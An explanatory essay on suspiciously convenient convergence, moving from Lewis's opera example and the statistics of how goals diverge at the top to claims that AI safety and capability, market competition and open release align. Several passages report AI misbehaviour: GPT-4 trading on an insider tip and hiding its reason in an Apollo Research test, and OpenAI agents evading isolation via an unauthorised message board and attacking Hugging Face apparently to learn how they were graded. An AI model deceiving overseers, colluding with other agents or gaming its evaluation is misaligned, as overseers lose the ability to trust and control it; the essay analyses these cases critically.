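# Suspiciously Convenient Convergence in Arguments about AI Safety and Capabilities

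## Why one option is seldom best for two goals

Suspicious convergence occurs when someone who already favours an option for one goal claims that it is also the best option for a different goal. The idea developed in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good, but it applies equally to arguments about artificial intelligence, where the two goals are usually commercial success and safety. People who build AI models often hold that what suits their business also keeps the public safe, and some critics reply that warnings of danger are just as convenient for the companies that issue them. How much suspicion such claims deserve depends first on how often one option ranks highest on two different measures.

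Gregory Lewis, a doctor, illustrated the problem in 2016 with a short dialogue. Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, and Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. A donor can choose among thousands of causes, so it would be odd if the best one for the arts were also the best for welfare. Eleanor may reasonably wonder whether Oliver went looking for reasons to keep giving to the opera. He could still be right, and Lewis notes that a biased speaker can have a sound argument.

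Lewis imagines scoring every option on two goals, X and Y, and plotting each option as a point. If the points form a shapeless cloud, you can't predict an option's score on Y from its score on X, and Lewis calls this no convergence. In strong convergence, the points fall on a rising straight line, so the options rank the same on both goals and the best for one is certain to be the best for the other. Most pairs of goals fall in between and show weak convergence, where the points form a tilted ellipse and options that do well on X tend to do well on Y, with plenty of exceptions. For example, people who run fast can usually throw far as well, and Kantians and utilitarians agree that assault, theft and lying are wrong, though they start from different principles.

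Under weak convergence, learning that the opera is best for the arts should raise Eleanor's estimate of its benefit to welfare, but it should not persuade her that the opera is best for welfare too. Lewis gives two reasons. First, trade-offs appear at the extremes. Among ordinary people, good runners tend to be good throwers, but an elite sprinter and an elite discus thrower train their bodies differently, and each gives up some of the other's skill. Second, even without a trade-off, chance can make the best option for one goal differ from the best option for another. Lewis had already noticed in *Why the tails come apart* (2015) that although good tennis players tend to serve fast, the very best players are not the fastest servers.

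*Why the tails come apart* uses a toy model to show how this can happen by chance. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness and on nothing else, and that the two are independent, so being more intelligent doesn't make anyone less conscientious. Take a population with ten people four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 people three above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The most conscientious of the ten will be around 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be around 3.0 above, for a total of 6.0. So the richest person probably comes from the second tier of intelligence, because that tier is so much larger that it is likely to include someone more conscientious than any of the ten.

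Two goals tend to diverge more on a shortlist. Readers of the same post pointed out that if you keep only the options with a high combined score, the correlation between X and Y among them is weaker and often negative, because an option with a mediocre X gets onto the list only if its Y is excellent. One reader noted that maths and verbal test scores rise together across all pupils but can be negatively correlated within a single school, since the school tends to select pupils with similar totals. Real decisions are mostly about shortlisted options, so the correlation across a whole field will tend to overstate how far two goals agree about the options being considered.

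### When a shared winner is likelier

One option can still be best for both goals, and Lewis lists conditions that make this more likely, such as having few options to choose from. If Oliver and Eleanor could choose only between giving to the opera and punching people in the face, giving to the opera would be better by almost any criterion.

The number of competing options depends partly on how broadly people describe them, though. One of Lewis's examples of a suspicious claim was that veganism is the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. A reader objected that "vegan" covers many menus, and could well include both the best one for animals and the best one for the environment. Lewis agreed that such overlap is less surprising when people compare a few broad classes, but he still found it strange for a minority of possible diets to be best on several unrelated counts. Anyone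 assessing a convenient claim should therefore ask whether it is about a broad direction, such as eating fewer animal products, or one particular plan.

One option is also more likely to be best for two goals when success at one is tightly correlated with success at the other. The best runner over 100 metres may well be the best over 200, but it would be astonishing if the same person also won the discus. An arguer who can name a single cause behind both benefits is arguing for a tight correlation, and this is the respectable way to defend a claim like Oliver's. Another reader defended veganism this way. Animals spend much of the energy in their feed on moving and thinking, which leaves less for growing flesh, so meat needs more land and water than plant food and causes more emissions. The animals also suffer in the process. These harms share a cause, so it is no coincidence that they occur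 together. But the reader conceded that health and taste do not clearly follow from that cause, and the claim that veganism is best at everything looks weakest on those two counts.

Lewis's remaining condition is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme scores are much more common than on a bell curve and the top option may be far ahead of the second. An option with such a lead can stay first even after other factors reorder the rest. However, a reader of *Why the tails come apart* ran some simulations and found that the top score on one measure was a less reliable guide to the top score on the other when tails were heavy. The most likely explanation is that the effect depends on what produces the extreme scores. If they come from a cause common to both goals, the same option will tend to win on both. If they come from something that matters only to Y, the option that happens to score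 highest on that factor will win on Y, almost regardless of how it does on X.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that scores on both goals follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that their correlation, r, is 0.6, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the scores fall on a straight line. This value is only illustrative, but it describes two goals that agree considerably.

When there are only two options, we can subtract the second option's score from the first's on X and on Y. These two differences are also normal and also have correlation r, and the same option wins on both goals exactly when the differences have the same sign. The probability of that is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gives this formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, along with tables and simulations for more than two options. With r = 0.6, arcsin(r) is about 0.64 radians, so the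 probability is about 0.5 + 0.20, or 70%. If Oliver were choosing between only two causes, he would therefore more likely be right than wrong.

The result is very different with 100 options. The best of 100 normal scores averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so Eleanor can expect 2.51 if she searches for the best option on Y. If she accepts the option Oliver chose for X, she should expect 0.6 × 2.51 = 1.50, because the best prediction of an option's Y, in standard deviations, is r times its X. A score of 1.50 is still good, better than about 93% of the options, but it is a full standard deviation below what she could expect from her own search.

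| Number of options | Average Y of the best option on Y | Average Y of the option chosen for X (r = 0.6) | Correlation needed for an even chance that one option is best on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | about 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The last column comes from Gwern's simulations. At a correlation of 0.6, one option is more likely than not to be best for both goals when there are four options, but not when there are five. With 100 options, the correlation must be 0.91 for the chance to reach 50%. At any correlation below 1, the chance keeps falling as options are added, until it is close to what luck alone would give.

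Critics can misuse these figures too, by concluding that X has little to do with Y because the best option for X is not the best for Y. Gwern warns against this, because even with a correlation of 0.9999 the two will differ if there are enough options. Height, for example, matters a great deal in basketball, even though the tallest player is not the best one.

### Three strengths of claim

People who say that an option serves two goals may mean different things. The weakest claim is that an option chosen for one goal *also helps* with the other. A stronger claim is that it is *good on balance*, considering both goals. The strongest is that it is *best for both*. People easily confuse these claims in conversation, and they often use evidence for the weakest to support the strongest.

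The example of 100 options shows how much the three claims differ. If "also helps" means doing better than the average option on Y, the option that scores highest on X also helps Y about 96% of the time. "Good on balance" holds up nearly as well. When the two goals get equal weight and their scores are added, that option achieves on average about 89% of the highest total available. Only "best for both" is improbable at first glance, so only someone making that claim has the special burden of explaining why the usual arithmetic fails in this case. Lewis made the same distinction about veganism. He had little objection to the claim that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and for health, worse on taste, and clearly superior overall.

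An option can be good on balance and still be worse overall than an available alternative. If Oliver and Eleanor had searched together for the option with the highest combined score, it would have averaged about 2.24 on each goal. That is 0.27 standard deviations lower than Oliver's favourite on the arts, but 0.74 higher on welfare. Someone who chooses an option for the first goal and then defends it on the second will usually miss a trade like this. Missing it is a better criticism of Oliver than the claim that the opera does no good.

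Oliver could fairly reply that if nobody knows how to measure what is good for Y, the winner on X may be the best guess anyone has. Lewis accepts this up to a point. With no other information, the opera is the best single guess for human welfare, though very probably a wrong one. But there usually is other information. A coach picking a relay team can time the runners instead of measuring how far they throw. The reply is strongest when direct estimates of Y are so poor that a well-measured proxy beats them, but even then Oliver would need to explain why he chose this proxy over others. Lewis complained that people who defended their favourite cause as a proxy for something larger tended not to explain this.

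### Clean air and the climate

Burning coal for electricity releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles that cause heart attacks and early deaths. Replacing coal plants with wind farms reduces all of these emissions, which helps both to limit warming and to protect health. Because coal contributes to both problems, one might expect these two goals to have the same best policy if any two public goals did.

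Driscoll, Buonocore and colleagues (2015), in *US power plant carbon standards and clean air and health co-benefits*, modelled three possible carbon rules for American power plants and estimated the effects of each in 2020. The mildest rule only required coal plants to run more efficiently. It cut carbon dioxide by 2.2%, but the improved plants ran for longer, sulphur emissions rose, and there were about ten extra deaths a year in the model. A moderate rule, which allowed trading between plants and put large sums into saving electricity, cut carbon dioxide by 23.6% and avoided 3,500 deaths a year. The strictest rule, which worked like a carbon tax, cut carbon dioxide by 39.8% but avoided fewer deaths than the moderate one, at 3,200 a year.

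So the tax did best on climate but came second on health, because under it power companies kept burning more fossil fuel, partly in coal plants that capture their carbon, and cut nitrogen oxides by less than under the moderate rule. The gap of 300 deaths between central estimates is too small to rely on heavily, and Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that such a rapid spread of carbon capture may seem implausible. But a separate federal standard for mercury and other toxic emissions avoids an estimated 7,600 deaths a year, more than twice as many as the best of the three carbon policies for health.

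A later study, *Optimizing Emissions Reductions from the U.S. Power Sector for Climate and Health* (Sergi, Adams and colleagues, 2020), modeled two ways to cut carbon dioxide from American power plants by 30%. One chose which plants to replace on climate grounds alone, and the other also counted health. Planning for climate alone produced health benefits worth $21–68 billion a year, more than the climate benefit of about $17 billion. Planning for both goals added another $9–36 billion a year for the same cut in carbon dioxide, but raised the cost of each ton avoided from $28 to $32.

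The two plans closed different plants because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, while the harm from sulphur depends on who lives downwind. The plan for climate alone closed more coal capacity in the West and Southwest. The joint plan concentrated on the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic states, where more people breathe the smoke. It improved health further with no loss of climate benefit, though new plants cost somewhat more. A planner who treated health as a side effect of climate policy would have missed this extra benefit. The model is simplified, with new plants replacing old ones overnight, but Sergi and colleagues found the extra benefit across most plausible assumptions. *Health co-benefits of climate change mitigation depend on strategic power plant retirements* (2021), a study of individual plants under future energy policies, likewise concluded that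 reducing deaths from air pollution "does not automatically align" with reducing emissions.

Two goals can conflict even when they mostly go together, as clean air and limiting climate change do. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues, 2018) had estimated that the change would avoid about 137,000 early deaths a year, a third of all those due to ships' exhaust. But it would also remove sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. That would eliminate about 80% of the cooling from ships' particles, equal to an increase of about 3% in the total warming influence of human activity. The effect on clouds is very uncertain, and scientists still disagree about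 how much the loss of these particles has mattered since. *Space-time signatures of surface warming accelerations since 1970* lists it among the proposed explanations for the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024, alongside the natural swing from La Niña to El Niño in the Pacific. Even so, few people would want the old fuel back, given the benefits of cleaner air.

A reader of Lewis's essay suggested adding to his list of suspicious claims the idea that building enormous language models is both a good way to make AI more capable and the best thing for its safety. This is one version of the claim that safety and capability advance together, so the companies building the most powerful models are also doing the most useful safety work. A second claim is that competition makes AI products safe, because customers will abandon a company whose models do harm. A third is that publishing a model's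 trained parameters for anyone to run and modify (open release) protects everyone better than keeping them private.

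## The case that safety and capability advance together

In February 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. OpenAI wrote of safety and capabilities, "It's a false dichotomy to talk about them separately." It said the two were correlated in many ways and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to increase. Correlation doesn't guarantee that increase, because safety and capability can advance together while capability advances faster.

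Defenders of the claim use at least five arguments, which depend on different facts. By the end of 2026, some of these arguments were much better supported than others.

### One technique, two benefits

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at continuing a text but unreliable at doing what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy, a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model by trial and error until its answers scored well with the second model.

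The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one test, and its extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The extra training made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax, but mixing in some of the original training text removed most of it. Later that year OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT.

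This is the best evidence for a shared cause, which section 1 described as the respectable way to defend a convenient claim. A model that does what people ask is easier to control and easier to sell. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further, arguing that controllability is part of making AI useful. He compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable by improving them rather than solving safety separately, because airlines have no use for an engine that fails.

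This will carry over to much stronger models only if the behaviour that pleases users still keeps a model safe. InstructGPT gave some reason for doubt. When researchers asked it for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did, because training it to follow instructions also made it better at following harmful ones. Human raters can also reward only what looks right to them, so as models take on work that raters can't check, training on approval may teach them to seem correct even when they aren't. The preference result is also weaker evidence than it looks. How much people like an answer is close to a measure of commercial appeal, so it can't show by itself that two separate goals agree.

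Other critics accept that the technique works, and object to it for that reason. In their view, safety researchers at AI companies supplied the step that turned a research project into a mass product, which attracted money and rivals and left less time for everything else. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's inventors, replied in 2023 that cruder methods would have made chatbots nearly as useful, so the speed-up was small. The size of the effect is hard to know, but both sides agree that work done for safety can increase capability. A company can then count the same project as progress on both.

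### Models worth studying

Before 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, and worked mostly on theory and toy problems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks this would have made an early slowdown nearly worthless. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the proposal made little sense then because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

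The general point seems right, since it is difficult to study how a model cheats if it is too weak to cheat. But Amodei probably overstates how little researchers could learn from the models of 2023. In November 2023 Apollo Research, a London safety group, put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The model traded on an insider tip and hid its reason from its manager. GPT-4 was already available when the open letter appeared, and the proposed pause would have left researchers free to study it.

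The need for capable models is also a reason to have today's models, but it is not enough reason to build the next ones. That would require showing that researchers will learn more from the next model than they still can from the current one, and that they will have time to apply what they learn before the following model arrives. Time is also useful outside the laboratory. Amodei himself now says that a slower pace would allow the public deliberation that society needs about AI. Legislators could have begun that deliberation in 2023 without a better model to examine.

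### The compute overhang

A compute overhang builds up when the world has far more computing power than AI developers are using. Suppose the computing power in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, and developers then stop for two years while factories keep making chips. The first run after the pause could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Society would get the whole increase at once, with no chance to learn from the models in between. On this view, building early is safer, while computing power is scarce and progress has to be gradual.

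OpenAI adopted the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many people at the company thought it would be safest if AGI arrived early and takeoff was slow, meaning gradual progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. OpenAI said that an early start would leave less of an overhang and make coordination easier, and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

The argument works only if the supply of chips doesn't depend much on AI development. That is doubtful, because manufacturers build factories when they expect customers. A long pause would make AI chips a worse investment and slow the growth in supply, while impressive new models make them a better investment and speed it up. Building early may therefore reduce the current overhang while leading to a far larger supply of chips.

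OpenAI's later pursuit of computing power made this problem clearer. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments for computing power at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Altman could answer that an overhang consists of *unused* chips, and that a company which uses its chips as soon as they arrive leaves none idle. That answer is consistent, but it loses most of the argument's original appeal, which was the hope that AGI would arrive while computing power was scarce. Someone who wants that has no reason to make computing power abundant sooner.

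OpenAI seems never to have formally withdrawn the argument, though its 2023 text suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. The writer Scott Alexander was unimpressed by this kind of promise. In his commentary on the plan, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he imagined ExxonMobil releasing a statement promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat.

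### A careful builder at the frontier

Anthropic justifies its existence on the grounds that if several companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for one of the leaders to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such a company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company, by developing safety methods that others copy and by pushing rivals to match its standards (the race to the top). Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

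Whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends partly on how much its entry hurries everyone, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without the careful company, the first very powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company enters, it has an even chance of getting there first, and its own model carries only a 10% risk, so the average risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by a third, the average returns to 20%, and the company's entry has not made anyone safer. A company that is more careful than its rivals therefore lowers the overall risk only if its care reduces the risk by more than the added hurry increases it. It also has to stay careful through years of competition with less careful companies.

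Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety practices doesn't justify leading the race to superintelligence. Its lead draws other companies into that race as well as into the race for better safety practices, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei grants in a footnote that a company could also set an example from second place, though he thinks the effect would be weaker.

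The history of the field gives this objection some force. The founders of DeepMind took the dangers of AI seriously from the start. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology alone. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic. Each time, adding a careful builder may have looked better than leaving the field to the existing ones, but the result was three competing companies where there had been one. We can't know what would have happened without them, though, and large technology firms would very likely have entered the field anyway.

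### AI that does the safety research

The last and most ambitious argument is that if AI can do research, it can do safety research, and a more capable AI will do it better and faster. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes OpenAI's intention to use AI first to help people evaluate complicated outputs and monitor complicated systems, and later to suggest new alignment techniques. In July 2023 the company created a team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. It disbanded the team the following year, but the general idea persisted.

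There is now much better evidence that AI can do research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) handled most of those problems. People still chose the priorities, and more than half of the tasks that agents successfully completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

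AI help with research will make AI safer only if it reaches safety research at least as quickly as capability research. It may not, because capability is easier to measure. A coding agent can run its code to see whether it works, while a proposed method for detecting deception may look successful until a model finds a way around it. People must also be able to trust the AI doing safety research before they know how to make AI trustworthy. A weaker model that people understand well could perhaps help check a slightly stronger one, which could then help check the next, but an early error could pass unnoticed into every later step.

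Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He does not believe that people are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with such help. If he is right, a company that counts on automated safety research is relying on work that nobody has done yet.

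### The change of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models (quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). By September Amodei was asking for an actual slowdown. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

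One was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The other was an incident in July, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

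In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board of this kind for months during training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also declined to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

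Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees, limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Neither promise amounted to a pause, and in his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

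METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside check on the claim about speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

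The main published measurement comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

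In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling of AI progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and only the methods have sped up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, speeding up methods by some factor without more experiments takes that factor squared in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses that AI is now multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about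 ten.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. Cotra judged that the company had apparently crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic declared the main threshold met, citing what it expected from future models.

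### What survives

The overhang argument is the weakest. OpenAI hoped that starting early would make progress gradual. But progress at Anthropic sped up sharply, even though training compute grew no faster, because AI had begun to do more of the research. A large supply of chips is then a hazard even if none are idle, since a company can use them to run more automated researchers. Part of the argument is still useful as advice about how to slow down. If governments limit training but let chips pile up, they may get the sudden jump that OpenAI warned about, so a sensible limit would have to cover computing power too.

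Amodei's point that safety researchers need capable models is still a fair, if overstated, reason for scepticism about a pause in 2023. But researchers now have models that deceive, cheat and cooperate in unwanted ways, and they lack the time to study them. The need for capable models is therefore no longer a reason to go faster, and the need for time is a reason to slow down. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time researchers need. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

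Training on human feedback made models both more useful and easier to direct, which supports the claim that work on one goal also helps with the other. Nothing that happened in 2026 changes this. The stronger claim, that safety will keep up if companies simply build better models, now looks very hard to defend. If it were true, the faster progress of 2026 would have brought equally fast progress in safety, and there would be no need to wait for prevention to catch up. LeCun could reply that OpenAI has every reason to fix agents that attack the wrong target, because they are a bad product. That is true, but the message board went unnoticed for months, and a company can't respond to a defect that neither it nor its customers have seen.

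The evidence for the careful builder is mixed. METR measured its acceleration at Anthropic, the company that presents itself as the careful one, as Mowshowitz's objection would predict. But Anthropic gave METR access, and soon after Amodei's essay OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. A call to slow down would probably have had less effect if it had come from a company with no capabilities work of its own to slow. Leading does seem to give a company influence, and the value of that influence depends on whether the leading companies do slow down.

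The idea that AI will do the safety research has become more credible, but also more dangerous to rely on. METR's findings make it hard to dismiss AI as a research assistant, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to cooperate and targeted the system that was grading them, which counts against any plan in which some AI agents check the work of others.

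METR's estimate also covers only capabilities, on tasks with clear answers, whereas the hardest part of safety research is often telling whether an answer is right. If AI multiplies the labour of capability researchers by ten and that of safety researchers by three, both groups will get more done, but safety will fall further behind. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capability research, but Anthropic stopped that part of the study before METR had reached a conclusion.

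## The cases for competition and for open release

Even if better models don't become safe by themselves, outside pressure might make them safe. It could come from the market, where dangerous products cost companies money, or from outsiders who look for faults in published models and build protections.

### Four ways profit could pay for safety

Economists who study product safety often start from a simple model, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies to AI. If a company and its customers know how risky its product is, customers will avoid a risky product or pay less for it, so the company gains by making it safer. If everyone has perfect information and the market works well, the company will spend as much on safety as society would want. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, concluded that AI companies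 have the same incentives as other companies, but that these incentives appear to be weaker.

The most direct pressure to make AI safe comes from customers. A bank that lets an AI agent move money will suffer if the agent makes mistakes, so it has reason to test several models and pay more for a reliable one. A Fortune profile of Anthropic, which had made its name selling to businesses, included the heading "Safety leads to sales". This pressure works only if customers can judge the risk and would bear the harm themselves. Askell and colleagues doubted that most customers could judge it. The public can't assess the software that helps fly a plane, and neural networks are hard to interpret even for the people who build them. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that works poorly when an accident can't be reversed.

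Liability can protect people who never bought the product. A carmaker that must compensate pedestrians as well as drivers for injuries from faulty brakes has a reason to protect both. Courts are beginning to hear such claims about AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

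Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to a particular company, which is difficult when the harm is diffuse, such as a loss of trust in online sources. The company must also be able to pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate its victims, and even a very rich firm is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. If a precaution removed the risk at a cost of $300 million a year, society would gain $700 million a year on average, but the company would lose $200 million a year by paying for it.

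Insurance could make companies budget for that distant loss this year. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident can charge careless companies more, inspect their work, or refuse to cover them until they improve. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management instead of excluding it* compares this to car insurance, where the premium depends on the driver's record and the car's safety features. But insurance also makes companies less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands more than make up for this.

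Insurers must also be able to estimate the risk, and AI companies must want the cover. If a disaster's damages would far exceed what a company could pay, the company has little reason to insure against the excess. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. Trout argues that insurance could do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put so little pressure on companies to prevent them, but that it is unlikely to do so without such a law. The proposal is convenient for Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although the company did not fund the research.

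Finally, companies compete for staff and reputation. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and those who do can usually choose between employers. If enough of them care about safety, a company that neglects it will lose them to its rivals. Unlike customers or insurers, recruits may care about harm to strangers even with no money at stake. But this works only if recruits can see what a company really does and care enough to turn down better pay or a more exciting project.

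### The race to the top

In his essay of November 2026, Amodei describes a race to the top driven mainly by recruitment. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, which he calls X, and some candidates with several offers choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". If they adopt it, the practice spreads without a law or an agreement between companies. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

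This argument is attractive because Anthropic's rivals don't have to share its motives. A company that doesn't care about safety may still copy X to stop losing engineers. Amodei explicitly rejects reading the phrase to mean that a careful company must build powerful AI before a careless one does.

In the model that Askell and colleagues use for competition between AI companies, two companies can each be careful or cut corners. With invented payoffs, each might get 8 if both are careful and 3 if both cut corners, while a company that cuts corners alone gets 10 and its careful rival gets nothing. The result is a race to the bottom, because each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful than if both cut corners.

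Now suppose that customers punish a company that cuts corners alone, so that it gets 6 instead of 10. A company then does better by being careful if it is more than 60% sure its rival will be careful too. If being careful alone also attracts good recruits, and so is worth 2 instead of nothing, the company needs to be only a little more than a third sure. So the race to the top can help just by reducing how much a company loses when it alone is careful, even if safety isn't profitable in every case.

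Askell and colleagues also considered why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought that regulation, liability and customers had most likely combined to raise minimum safety standards to a level most people accept. They also noted that being first is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's mistakes. If being first matters less in AI than companies assume, they have less to gain by skimping on safety.

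Amodei concedes that there is a tension between pulling rivals up and speeding up the field. This matters in the game above because a faster race raises the payoff for cutting corners alone. If that payoff rose from 6 to 8, a company would gain nothing by being careful, even if it were certain that its rival would be. Amodei says that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, a claim about its conduct that outsiders can partly check.

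Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but thinks it can mislead rivals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention a practice because they think they should, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. A more serious problem is that recruits can reward only what they can see. They will hear about a published safety policy, but they probably won't know whether a company cut short a tedious security review before its last release. Rivals could therefore copy the visible practices and save money on the rest.

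Amodei does not think the race to the top is enough. Most of the essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced work. He also rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, and says that obeying new AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits.

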